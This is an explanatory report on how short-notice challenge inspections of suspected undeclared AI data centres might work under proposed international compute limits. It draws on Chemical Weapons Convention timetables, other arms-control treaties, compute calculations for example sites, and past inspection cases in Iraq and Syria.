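# Rapid on-site inspection of suspected AI facilities after an alleged violation

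## What a rapid inspection is and what it would look for at an AI site

A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a particular site, which one state requests because it suspects another of breaking an agreement there. The idea comes from arms control, where the Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to request one. Researchers have proposed a similar right for artificial intelligence, in case states ever agree to limit the size of the models anyone may build or the number of specialised chips anyone may run unobserved. No such agreement exists yet, so any account of an AI inspection relies on proposals, inferences from other treaties or calculations.

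Suppose that one state accuses another of running a secret data centre. The accused state never reported the building, which looks like a warehouse from the road. About a thousand AI chips inside have supposedly spent the last month training a model larger than the agreement allows. The accuser has satellite images showing more cooling equipment on the roof than a warehouse needs, and customs records of chips that never reached any facility on the official list. It therefore asks for an inspection, becoming the "requesting state", while the accused becomes the "inspected state". Inspectors would try to find out whether the building holds AI chips, how many it holds, whether cables join them into one machine, and what that machine has been computing. These questions get harder in that order, because inspectors can answer the first by looking inside, but the last is about computation that may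 have ended before they arrived.

The suspicion behind an inspection often starts with national technical means, a state's own intelligence sources such as satellites and signals interception. The inspection team enters the country at the point of entry, an airport or port, and many treaty time limits start there. It then travels to the perimeter, the agreed boundary of the area under inspection, and records or searches whatever leaves, which is called exit monitoring. Inside the perimeter, the inspected state may shield secrets unrelated to the accusation if it finds another way to answer the accusation. This negotiated entry is called managed access.

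Much of the inspection under existing treaties is routine, meaning scheduled or periodic visits to declared sites, which the state has itself reported under the agreement. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, provided for 18 on-site inspections a year, in which inspectors did things like count the warheads on deployed missiles. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) takes this as a precedent for visits to data centres, and adds inspectors who stay at a facility permanently and challenge inspections, which are made on suspicion. An undeclared site can only receive a challenge inspection, but a declared site can receive one as well as routine visits. A state may report a data centre truthfully, pass every routine visit, and still face a challenge over what the machines did between visits.

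### Four possible violations

Wasil and colleagues sort violations into unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, similarly distinguish secret computing in known data centres from computing in hidden ones. It helps inspectors on site to divide violations more finely, into undeclared accelerators, an undeclared data centre, a training run above a limit, and prohibited research, because the kind of evidence differs for each.

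An accelerator is a chip specialised for AI computation, such as a GPU. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that current accelerators have unusually large amounts of fast memory and special circuits for multiplying matrices, so a trained eye can recognise them. Finding some would not prove a violation, because the draft would let a state keep small sets of accelerators anywhere, up to the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100s (a common data-centre GPU). A larger set would have to be in a declared facility if the chips are in one place, share a link faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on one job. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in the same building would exceed the allowance. Inspectors would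 therefore have to count the chips and trace the cables between them.

A whole undeclared data centre leaves more evidence, much of it detectable from outside. Wasil and colleagues list cooling units in satellite images, heat in infrared ones, and unexplained demand on the electricity grid. They also list ways to hide these signs, which are to put the building underground, pump the heat into a large body of water, or place the computers inside a power plant. Scher and colleagues consider sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents hard to hide and think that intelligence services could probably find those of around 10,000. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. These are judgements rather than measured detection rates, but they suggest that the warehouse in the accusation above is about the size at which satellites and power records stop being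 enough and an on-site inspection is needed.

A training run is the computation that produces or changes an AI model, whereas inference is the use of a finished one. The same accelerators can do both, and the racks look alike either way, so an inspector could not tell a forbidden training run from a chatbot service by looking at them. The distinguishing evidence is mostly in files: the training code, the logs, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights (its learned numbers) saved during or after training. Wasil and colleagues therefore doubt that data-centre inspections could detect unauthorised training unless the chips keep some form of activity log, and they name doctoring the logs as an obvious way to evade that check. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about the long run. They describe six separate layers of checking that could each give evidence of compliance, but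 the layers that depend on chip features or attached sensors still need a lot of development. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence are the layers closest to ready.

The rule limits computation, even though computation is hard to see afterwards, because the alternatives are worse. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, finds that present techniques cannot reliably establish the inner workings of a frontier model to another party's satisfaction, but that the amount of computing power and its division between training and inference could be verified now or soon. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but settled for limiting computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They propose to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a FLOP being one arithmetic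 operation on a computer, and to require approval and monitoring from 10^22 upwards. For further training of models that predate the agreement, the ban would start at 10^23. An inspector would therefore need to know which model a run started from as well as how large the run was. For example, a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP could be approved for a new model, but would be a violation if it started from an old checkpoint.

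Prohibited research leaves the least evidence for inspectors to find. The draft would restrict work that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, which a few people can do with a whiteboard and ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress at the frontier. To detect prohibited research, they would rely mainly on interviews, whistleblowers and auditors placed inside selected organisations. They concede that a small group pursuing some other approach to machine intelligence might escape notice. A site visit could still help if inspectors found an unapproved method in the code for a training run, because that would be evidence that someone had been doing the research. Otherwise, a rapid inspection seems a poor way to detect this violation.

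### The parts of an AI data centre

The accelerators sit in servers, and the servers sit in racks, which are tall metal cabinets. The number of accelerators per rack varies, but a single Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 and far exceeds the allowance of 16 H100s. Racks are a convenient unit for inspectors, who can count them from the end of a corridor and then open some.

In a large training run, thousands of accelerators work on one model and constantly exchange intermediate results over the network that joins them. Scher and colleagues observe that training with the methods of 2025 needs much higher bandwidth between chips than inference does, so they would allow only slow cables where a state claims to do only inference. Inspectors could also use the speed of the links as evidence. Slow links would count strongly against a large run. Fast links between all the racks would not prove that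 anyone trained a model, since an owner may have bought them for other reasons. Slow links would become weaker evidence if developers got better at training over them, which is why the draft would also restrict research on such training.

Storage holds the training data, code, logs and checkpoints. Its contents could provide the most direct evidence of what the site computed, but it is also the easiest component to wipe or carry away.

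Power and cooling equipment, such as transformers, backup generators, chillers and pipes, is bulky, visible from outside and slow to remove, but it reveals rather little about what the computers were doing. Wasil and colleagues think a site's energy use could be converted into a rough estimate of the operations it performed, though they caution that such coarse measurements may only catch large violations. Emptying the building would not erase the electricity company's records, because they are kept elsewhere, but this advantage is an inference that nobody has tested at an AI site.

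### How much computation a site can perform

The size of a training run follows from four quantities:

total FLOP = number of accelerators × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that the manufacturer states for one accelerator. Utilisation is the share of that speed the run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

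This report uses two invented sites as examples, a large example site with 100,000 accelerators and a small example site with 1,000. Each accelerator has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, close to the 989 × 10^12 that Scher and colleagues give for an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Both sites run at 40% utilisation and have 72 accelerators per rack. The small site performs 1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second, so it would reach the proposed ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP in 10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^17) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The large site would reach it in a hundredth of that time.

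| | Large example site | Small example site |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Racks | 1,389 | 14 |
| FLOP per second at 40% utilisation | 4 × 10^19 | 4 × 10^17 |
| Time to 10^22 FLOP | about 4 minutes | about 7 hours |
| Time to 10^23 FLOP | about 42 minutes | about 3 days |
| Time to 10^24 FLOP | about 7 hours | about 29 days |
| Time to 10^25 FLOP | about 3 days | about 9½ months |

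This creates a trade-off for anyone who hopes to catch a violation in progress. Intelligence services would almost certainly know about the large site, but it can cross the limit in several hours, so a challenge inspection there would nearly always come after the violation. The small site needs a month, which is long enough for a team to arrive during the run, but its 14 racks would fit in a large room. At the 2025 price quoted by Scher and colleagues, roughly $500,000 for 16 H100s, its chips would cost some $31 million, against about $3 billion for the large site. A ministry or a medium-sized company could hide the smaller sum in its accounts. The small site also falls below the scale that Baker and colleagues set out to cover, which is thousands of chips over several months.

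An inspector can directly observe only two of the formula's inputs, the number of accelerators and their model, which fixes the peak speed. Utilisation and time depend on how the site was run in the past. The small site's run would have taken 58 days at 20% utilisation and 19 days at 60%. Number format matters too, because many chips run about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and under the draft the faster operations would count in full. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. Under the assumptions used for the two example sites, the same chips would need nearly five years.

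Inspectors can still use the formula to clear a suspected site when the history is missing, because utilisation cannot exceed 100%. Even at 100%, which no site reaches in practice, the small site would need 11.6 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, or 5.8 days if it ran at double speed in 8-bit arithmetic. If reliable records showed that the warehouse had electricity for only five days, it could not have trained a forbidden model from scratch, whatever the logs contained, unless part of the run took place elsewhere.

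### The legal position in December 2026

No publicly known international agreement gives inspectors a right to enter an AI site in another state, but there are proposals. Martin and Kelly (2026) added one in November in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*. They argue that frontier development can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

The most important development between governments is a dialogue between the United States and China, reported in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official wording. The two sides will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for AI incidents, but the quoted passages include neither limits on training nor visits to sites. In November, US Treasury Secretary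 Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent then announced an understanding that humans must take part in any military decision that uses AI, according to The Straits Times's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks contains this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

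Twenty states, including Germany and Canada, called in September for a global oversight body, but the United States abstained, as Hallas (2026) reported in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*. The United States has preferred an accord with its own companies. The signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors of model safety by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Those auditors would work for the companies, and a foreign government that suspected a violation could not send them to inspect a site.

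The European Union has gone furthest in binding law. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from providers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models, and fine companies that refuse. These powers apply to firms that sell in the EU market, and they would not let an inspector enter a warehouse in another country.

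## Who orders an inspection and how long entry takes

Before anyone could look inside the warehouse, somebody would have to order an inspection, and the inspectors would have to travel there. The nearest model for AI is the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Scher and colleagues based the inspections in their draft agreement on the convention's challenge inspections. The timetable for these is largely untried. Masahiko Asada, in *The challenge inspection system of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, noted around 2005 that no member had ever requested one. The deadlines still show how much delay governments were willing to accept and where it comes from.

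### The chemical procedure, hour by hour

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the inspections. It has a technical staff under a Director-General and an Executive Council of 41 member states. Under Article IX of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, any member may request an inspection of any place that another member controls, and the accused member has no right to refuse. A prudent government would first ask the Director-General whether a team could leave at once, which the rules permit.

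The requesting state sends its request to the Council and the Director-General at the same time, and the Director-General acknowledges it within an hour. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, reproduces the annex containing the detailed rules. The requesting state must name the state it accuses, the point of entry, and the size and type of the site. It must also explain which obligation it thinks the other state has broken, and on what information. It can withhold the exact location until the Director-General has to notify the inspected state. The location should include coordinates to the nearest second if possible, which is about 30 metres on the ground, and a proposed perimeter at least 10 metres outside any building.

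The Council has 12 hours from the request to stop the inspection. To do so, three quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, must vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state may take part. If both sit on the Council, 39 members remain, and the inspection goes ahead if any nine of them support it, abstain or stay away. Asada calls this a "red light" formula and argues that it also affects how much evidence the requesting state needs. The Council would debate whether the request is an abuse, not whether the accusation is true, and he expects that an inspection would go ahead almost automatically.

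Preparations for the inspection begin as soon as the Director-General finds the request complete, and under Article IX the Council's deliberations must not delay them. At least 12 hours before the team is due at the point of entry, the Director-General tells the inspected state which site the inspectors want to see, who they are and when they will arrive. This notice period can run at the same time as the Council's 12 hours to vote.

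Once the team has landed, the two sides have to settle the perimeter. The inspected state has 24 hours from the team's arrival to accept the requested perimeter or propose another that contains the whole of it. For example, if the warehouse stands on an industrial estate and the requesting state drew its perimeter just outside the warehouse walls, the inspected state could propose the fence around the estate. The inspected state must begin recording vehicles leaving the site within 12 hours of the team's arrival, and must bring the team to one of the two perimeters within 36 hours.

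If the two sides still disagree, they may negotiate at the estate fence for up to 72 more hours, after which the fence becomes the final perimeter. In either case, the inspectors must have access to the area they originally asked for within 108 hours of landing (36 for transport plus 72 for talks). The deadline applies only to entry through the perimeter, and what they may see in a particular room is subject to managed access.

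The team may then inspect for 84 hours, unless the inspected state agrees to an extension. The team must give the Director-General a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning home. The inspected state receives a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection, and the final version is due within 30 days. If every stage took as long as the rules allow, the inspection would end about eight and a half days after the notice.

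### Why a secret site is the slower case

The latest permitted entry, counted from the minimum notice, follows from adding the stages:

undeclared site: 12 + 108 = 120 hours

many declared sites: 12 + 24 + 3 = 39 hours

At a declared site the team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of landing, and the briefing there may take no more than three hours. At laboratories and test sites that a state has declared because it once used them to develop chemical weapons, the parties may negotiate at the perimeter for 12 hours instead of three, so entry could come as late as 48 hours after the notice. Asada also calculates a total of roughly 120 hours for an inspection in which the parties dispute the perimeter. All these totals are based on the minimum notice from the Director-General, and a longer notice would add to each.

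An undeclared site gets three times as long as a declared one, mainly because nobody has agreed on anything about it in advance. A declared chemical plant has a boundary on file and may have an agreement with the OPCW about what inspectors can see, while an undeclared site has neither. The undeclared site may also have nothing to do with chemical weapons, because the right to inspect extends to any building in the country, including a naval headquarters or a company's research laboratory. An innocent state needs some time to cover sensitive things unrelated to the inspection, and the negotiators could not give that time only to innocent states.

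A cheating state therefore gains 81 hours by leaving a site off its list. This may not matter much for chemical weapons. Asada quotes an arms control expert who thought the delay tolerable because modern equipment can find traces of chemical agents in a reaction vessel even after thorough cleaning. But there is no reason to expect deleted files to leave traces in the same way.

An AI site could also commit a violation while inspectors wait to enter. In 120 hours the small example site could perform 4 × 10^17 × 432,000 = 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which exceeds the draft's limit of 10^23 for further training of an old model. The site could start a prohibited run when the notice came and finish it about two days before it had to admit the inspectors. In 39 hours it could perform 5.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below that limit. These figures suggest that an AI agreement should not simply copy the chemical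 timetable.

### Consent and warrants in the United States

A treaty sets deadlines for governments, but many of the buildings that inspectors might want to enter belong to companies. The United States has rules for this, at least for chemical inspections, in *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*, regulations of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). They cover any private site, whether or not its owner has ever had to declare anything.

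BIS sends the site a written notice with a request for consent. The owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge may consent and has four hours from receiving the notice to answer. Without consent, BIS helps the Department of Justice seek a criminal warrant. If the government cannot deliver the notice to anyone, it may post the notice prominently at the site.

If BIS passed on the notice the moment it arrived and the owner used all four hours before refusing, the chemical timetable would still leave the government 116 hours to obtain a warrant for an undeclared site and 35 hours for many declared ones. It would be harder to show probable cause, which the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires for a warrant, along with a particular description of the place to be searched. The regulations require BIS to include in the notice whatever appropriate evidence or reasons the requesting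 state supplied. But a foreign government may be reluctant to supply its best evidence, since that could reveal how its intelligence services got it, and an American judge might then have to decide without it.

The chemical treaty allows for the possibility that a judge will refuse a warrant. The inspected state must give the greatest degree of access it can, but it may take account of its constitutional obligations on property and searches, provided it does not use them to conceal a violation. Asada concludes that a government that failed to get a warrant in time would not be in breach, and that this weakens the inspection system. He says Japanese law relies on fining an owner who refuses, which makes an inspection less certain to happen than a warrant does. The American implementing law of 1998 also lets the President refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Asada notes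 that the treaty has no such exception, so a President who used this power would violate the treaty.

None of these rules would apply to a data centre accused of illegal training. The United States would need a new law that specifies who can consent to an inspection when one company owns the building, another owns the servers, and a third rents the servers by the hour. Under the chemical rule, any of the three might be able to consent if it had authority to speak for the facility.

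### Who decides under other agreements

Other arms control agreements give the decision to quite different people, and the table compares them with the chemical treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can use the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that widens its inspectors' access, and can request a special inspection when it finds a state's ordinary information inadequate. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) has never entered into force. The INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, ended in 2019, and New START expired in February 2026.

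| Agreement | Who decides | Vote | Notice | Time to access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | A member requests; the Council can stop it | 31 of 41 to stop it | 12 hours before arrival | 108 hours after arrival; 27 at many declared sites |
| IAEA Additional Protocol | IAEA staff | None | 24 hours; 2 hours at a site that inspectors are already visiting | When the notice runs out |
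| IAEA special inspection | IAEA staff, with the state's agreement; the Board of Governors can demand urgent action | None for the request; a majority of governors present and voting for the demand | As promptly as possible after consultation | No fixed limit |
| CTBT | Executive Council, at a member's request | 30 of 51 to approve it, within 96 hours | 24 hours before arrival | Arrival within 6 days of the request, then up to 36 hours to reach the area |
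| INF Treaty | The other party | None | 16 hours before arrival | Team named the site 4 to 24 hours after arrival; transport within 9 hours |
| New START | The other party | None | 32 hours before arrival | After arrival, once the team had named the site |
| 2015 Iran nuclear deal | The IAEA requested; a Joint Commission settled disputes | 5 of 8 | The IAEA's written request | Up to 24 days if disputed (14 + 7 + 3) |

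An inspection under the chemical treaty goes ahead unless 31 governments vote to stop it, whereas one under the CTBT needs 30 votes to start. A government that abstains to avoid offending anyone therefore helps the requesting state under the chemical treaty and the accused state under the CTBT. Under the CTBT, up to seven and a half days can pass between the request and the inspectors' arrival in the area. The treaty's negotiators could accept this delay because an underground nuclear explosion leaves radioactive gases and aftershocks that persist for weeks.

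Inspections under INF and New START needed no vote because each party had the right to a certain number a year, to use as it liked. The most useful feature of both treaties was that inspectors announced a visit before they named the site. An INF team gave 16 hours' notice of its arrival but named the site only after landing, and the host then had nine hours to take it there. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state knows the location for up to 120 hours before the inspectors enter. However, INF and New START inspectors could choose only from sites the other party had declared. A challenge inspection of a secret warehouse could also delay naming the site, but neither treaty provides experience of doing this at an undeclared site.

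The shortest notice in the table, two hours under the Additional Protocol, also applies to sites the state has declared. At an undeclared location, IAEA inspectors would begin by taking environmental samples, such as surface wipes, which would not reveal what the computers there had calculated.

The Iran deal is the closest precedent for a body on which the accused has a seat. If Iran and the IAEA could not agree on access within 14 days, the eight members of the Joint Commission had seven days to advise on a solution, and Iran then had three days to carry it out, so access could be delayed by up to 24 days. Iran was one of the eight members, but it could not block a decision even with the support of Russia and China, because five votes were enough.

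### Whether an accused state could block an AI inspection

Versions of the draft AI agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) differ on this point. In the November 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China, which must both agree before a challenge inspection can go ahead. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps the rule and describes it as unanimous consensus.

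The other version, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a much larger Council. Article III gives it 15 members with one vote each. Five are the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and ten are elected by region. Under Article X, a majority of the Council can approve a challenge inspection, which most naturally means eight votes. Since ten members make a quorum, six votes might be enough if only those present count, but that reading fits the wording less well.

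A consensus requirement would let an accused member of the Council block an inspection. The paper states that the Council does not adopt a proposal without consensus, and it contains no rule that excludes the accused from the decision. If the United States suspected a warehouse in China, China would have to approve the inspection, and vice versa. The agreement exists chiefly to restrain these two countries' AI programmes.

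The rule would work better against member states other than the United States and China, because those two could jointly order an inspection in any of them without giving the inspected state a vote. Either country could still protect an ally by refusing to agree.

There is a political case for the veto. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement is not viable without both the United States and China, and that powerful states will join only if it suits their security interests. A government that would never give up control over its own territory might accept a treaty with a veto. The draft also gives both countries other sources of information. Each would run its own verification efforts, and the agreement's technical body would have to pass them everything it received. Inspectors from both countries would have to be present and approve before any large permitted training run could start.

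But those safeguards work mainly at declared sites. A warehouse that officially contains no computers would have no stationed inspector, so the veto would matter most at undeclared sites, where the other checks are weakest. The requesting state could treat a refusal as evidence of guilt, but a state might also refuse to protect a military secret unrelated to the alleged violation.

A blocked inspection would also leave the requesting state with poor alternatives. It could complain to the Council, but the Council would again need consensus to find a violation. It could also take the protective actions in the draft's Article XII, which are open to any party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. These range from trade restrictions to targeted cyber or military attack, which the draft permits only in emergencies or after a state has exhausted the alternatives.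 The requesting state could argue that a vetoed inspection was an exhausted alternative, so the harshest responses could remain open even after the accused member had blocked the mildest way to test the accusation.

The chemical treaty's remedy cannot simply be added to the draft because it excludes both the requesting and the inspected state from the vote. If the United States and China accused each other, a Council of two would have no one left to vote. INF and New START suggest a better approach for an agreement between two powers, which is to make inspection a right and limit how often a party may use it. The draft already limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one party's territory, so the veto adds little further protection against harassment.

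Under the majority rule in the website version, no single member can veto an inspection. To block one, an accused member would need seven others to vote against it, abstain or be absent. This is still considerably easier than stopping a chemical inspection, because the requesting state needs eight votes in favour, whereas under the chemical treaty the inspection goes ahead if other members are indifferent.

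The cap of 20 inspections a year is close to what the missile treaties allowed, which was 20 a year under INF in its first years and 18 under New START. Inspectors under those treaties chose from lists of declared bases, whereas a hidden data centre could be in almost any large building with a good power supply. If a country had 200 buildings that could plausibly hold the small example site, and one of them did, inspecting 20 at random would give a 10% chance of finding it in a year. Twenty inspections are enough to follow up good intelligence, but they cannot replace it. All the requesting states would also have to share the 20, since neither version divides them among states.

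### Whether 24 hours is practicable

Both versions of the draft require the inspected state to grant access within 24 hours of the Council calling for an inspection, but the inspection article sets no deadline for the Council to decide. The chemical treaty's 120 hours run from the first notice of the location and include the vote by that treaty's own Council, so the two limits are not directly comparable. Under the draft, a member of a two-state Council would hear of an accusation against itself as soon as the other member raised it. It would probably learn the location as well, since the Council has to consider the evidence about a particular site. Its warning time would therefore be 24 hours plus the length of the Council's discussion.

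On its website, If Anyone Builds It would also require the Council to try for 24 hours to reach consensus on matters of substance before voting. This clause appears among the rules for changing technical definitions and may apply only to them. If it did apply to inspections, it would double the time to 48 hours.

The draft's procedure for disputes could add much more time. Under Article XI, a party raises its concern with the other party, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to provide clarification. If that does not resolve the issue, the first party may request a challenge inspection. Five days is 120 hours, so by this route the accused party would have at least 144 hours' warning before it had to let inspectors in, which is more than the chemical treaty allows. Article X also lets a party request an inspection directly, and an accuser that wanted surprise would presumably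 do that. Scher and colleagues shortened the chemical treaty's ten days for clarification to five because digital developments spread quickly, and they concede that five may still be too long.

Whether inspectors could arrive within 24 hours depends mostly on preparations made long before any accusation. The general rules in the OPCW's treaty text require members to issue inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least two years. Members must also choose points of entry from which a team can reach any site in the country within 12 hours, and provide a standing clearance number for chartered aircraft so that nobody has to negotiate permission to land. The inspected state may check the team's equipment at the airport, but may not refuse it if it is on the OPCW's approved list and has the right documents.

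Under those rules, a chemical weapons inspection team could in principle reach the site 24 hours after the notice, with 12 hours before it lands and 12 to travel to the site. The limit for challenge inspections is much longer because it allows time to argue over the perimeter. The MIRI draft appears faster mostly because it has no provision for such an argument. An inspected state could still dispute where the site ended, and the draft's inspection article does not specify what would happen then.

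By a rough estimate, 24 hours would be tight for a team that starts from a distant headquarters. The chemical rules require the OPCW to file a flight plan at least six hours before take-off from the last airfield outside the inspected state's airspace. Suppose the team flies direct and cannot file the plan until the Council has decided. If the flight takes 11 hours, the formalities and equipment check two, and the drive three, the team would arrive 6 + 11 + 2 + 3 = 22 hours after the decision. If the drive took the full 12 hours that the chemical rules allow for, the team would arrive after 31 hours. Without standing visas, getting visas could alone take longer than that.

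Equipment might cause more trouble for AI inspectors than it does for chemical weapons inspectors. No list of approved equipment exists for AI inspections, and the inspected state would have good reason to examine the inspectors' computers closely, since a device that can read a server's logs might also copy a model or plant malicious software. An agreement could address this by storing sealed, approved sets of equipment in each large country in advance. Some inspectors might already be there too, because the draft places American and Chinese inspectors at the sites of large permitted training runs. However, both the requesting and the inspected state would have to approve the team. The draft provides for lists of approved inspectors but, unlike the chemical treaty, does not rule out objections once an inspection has begun.

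In the United States, the government would also need the owner's consent or a warrant. If a future AI law copied the four-hour rule and the owner refused at the last minute, the government would have 20 hours to find a judge, present foreign intelligence and obtain a warrant. That seems possible if the case is well prepared, but optimistic otherwise.

The draft's deadline also binds only the inspected state, which must grant access within 24 hours even if no inspectors have arrived. If the inspectors needed 31 hours, the state would have complied, but the site would have had seven hours more than planned. The simplest remedy, used in the chemical treaty, is to send the team while the Council is still deciding and recall it if the Council decides against the inspection. With that change and standing visas, 24 hours looks feasible for a site within a few hours of a major airport. For remote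 sites, a 36-hour limit would be more realistic, though the extra 12 hours would let the small example site perform another 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP.

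## What delay has cost past inspections

Even 36 hours would be quick by historical standards. In the best-known disputes since 1991, inspectors entered suspected nuclear and chemical sites days, months or years after they first had reason to go, and the accused state often used the time to empty, rebuild or demolish the site. Most of these visits came about through Security Council resolutions, special missions or IAEA safeguards (the agency's checks on nuclear material), and none was a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Although none of the sites was an AI facility, these cases are the best guide to what governments do with extra time and what evidence survives it.

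### Iraq in 1991

After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it on 3 April 1991 to declare its nuclear material and equipment and let the IAEA inspect them. The agency had already been inspecting part of Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear research centre, twice a year. Thorne (1992), who led one of the missions that followed the order, estimates in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the inspected areas made up little more than a quarter of the site.

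The first team flew in on 14 May, 41 days after the resolution. Iraqi staff readily showed it where they had buried reactor fuel that the IAEA had been tracking before the war. Elsewhere at Tuwaitha the inspectors found almost nothing. Bombs had wrecked the buildings, but somebody had since stripped out the equipment, demolished more of some buildings, scattered debris over the traces and burned records. Tarmiya, another suspected site, was similarly bare, but its huge electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets did not fit Iraq's claim that it was a transformer factory.

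A second team arrived on 22 June with better intelligence. Reconnaissance photographs showed that Iraqis had dug up large discs from a spot outside Tuwaitha as soon as the first team had left. The discs were magnets for calutrons, machines that enrich uranium by bending a beam of its atoms in a magnetic field. The inspectors followed the equipment to an army camp at Abu Ghraib, where guards turned them away. They got in three days later, after protests at the highest level, but the equipment was gone.

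About three days later, the team drove to another camp, near Fallujah, without telling the Iraqis where it was going. The guards again refused entry. During the argument, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving through a rear exit. Two others chased it by car and, despite warning shots from Iraqi soldiers, photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with the equipment. The Iraqis had left in such a hurry that they had not fully covered much of it.

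The two camps are close to a controlled comparison because both involved the same country, the same equipment and a refusal at the gate, within about a week of each other. The Iraqis had three days to clear Abu Ghraib, but at Fallujah they had only the time they spent arguing with the inspectors at the gate. Surprise worked at Fallujah, even though the inspectors were kept out, because loading a hundred lorries took time and someone was watching the back exit. An AI site could be emptied faster, since the small example site's 14 racks would probably fit on one or two large lorries.

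Once the photographs existed, Iraq quickly began to disclose more. On 7 July it handed over a list of equipment for three methods of enrichment, and its declaration revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. It had buried most of the equipment around the desert and had tried to blow up some of the magnets, but the metal was too thick.

In September a sixth team, again acting on intelligence, searched two buildings in central Baghdad where the weapons programme had left many papers. Iraqi officials confiscated some of the documents, and the inspectors refused to give up a second set, according to the United Nations' *UNSCOM*, a chronology of events. The Iraqis then kept the team in a car park from 24 to 28 September, according to Thorne's chronology. The inspectors left with a progress report on the design of a bomb, along with payrolls and organisation charts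 that showed the programme's size.

The inspectors did not find everything. On 10 September 1991, twelve days before the sixth mission began, Iraq's weapons team had issued another progress report, 198 pages long. It covered the year to June 1991, which the seized papers did not. The inspectors arrived without warning and kept the papers they seized while under siege, but they missed this major report and learned of it only when Iraq gave it to the IAEA in 1995.

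### Syria's destroyed reactor

In Iraq, inspectors had the backing of a Security Council resolution and were dealing with a defeated government. They had neither advantage in Syria. Israel bombed a large building at Dair Alzour, in the eastern desert, on 6 September 2007, and inspectors first entered the site on 23 June 2008, more than nine months later.

Syria caused only part of this delay. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2010), the agency did not receive the allegation that the building had been a nuclear reactor until April 2008. By then, about seven of the nine months had passed. The agency later said it regretted that the information came late and that force was used before it could establish the facts. A government that suspects a violation may delay reporting it to protect its sources or because it prefers to act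 alone, and a deadline for inspectors would not shorten that delay.

Syria cleared the site within seven weeks of the attack. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) uses satellite images to reconstruct the work. Syrian crews covered parts of the ruin, took away much of the equipment, then demolished and buried the rest. Before the attack, pipes ran from a river pumping station to the building and back towards the river, as a reactor's cooling system would require. Afterwards, Syria removed sections of the return pipe and connected the pumps to a water treatment plant about 5 km away, the purpose it claimed they had always served.

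The inspectors still found particles of processed natural uranium, graphite and stainless steel in their samples. Syria said the uranium came from Israeli missiles, but the IAEA thought this improbable because of the particles' shape and distribution. The graphite particles were too small for the laboratory to test whether they were pure enough for a reactor. The agency also compared old satellite images of the site with a similar reactor in North Korea and calculated that the pumps could have removed 25 megawatts of heat. It concluded in May 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor.

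Syria refused to let inspectors return to Dair Alzour or visit three related locations, whose purpose the IAEA could not assess. It also refused to show inspectors the debris, arguing that it had disposed of the debris and that the request had come too late, more than a year after the bombing.

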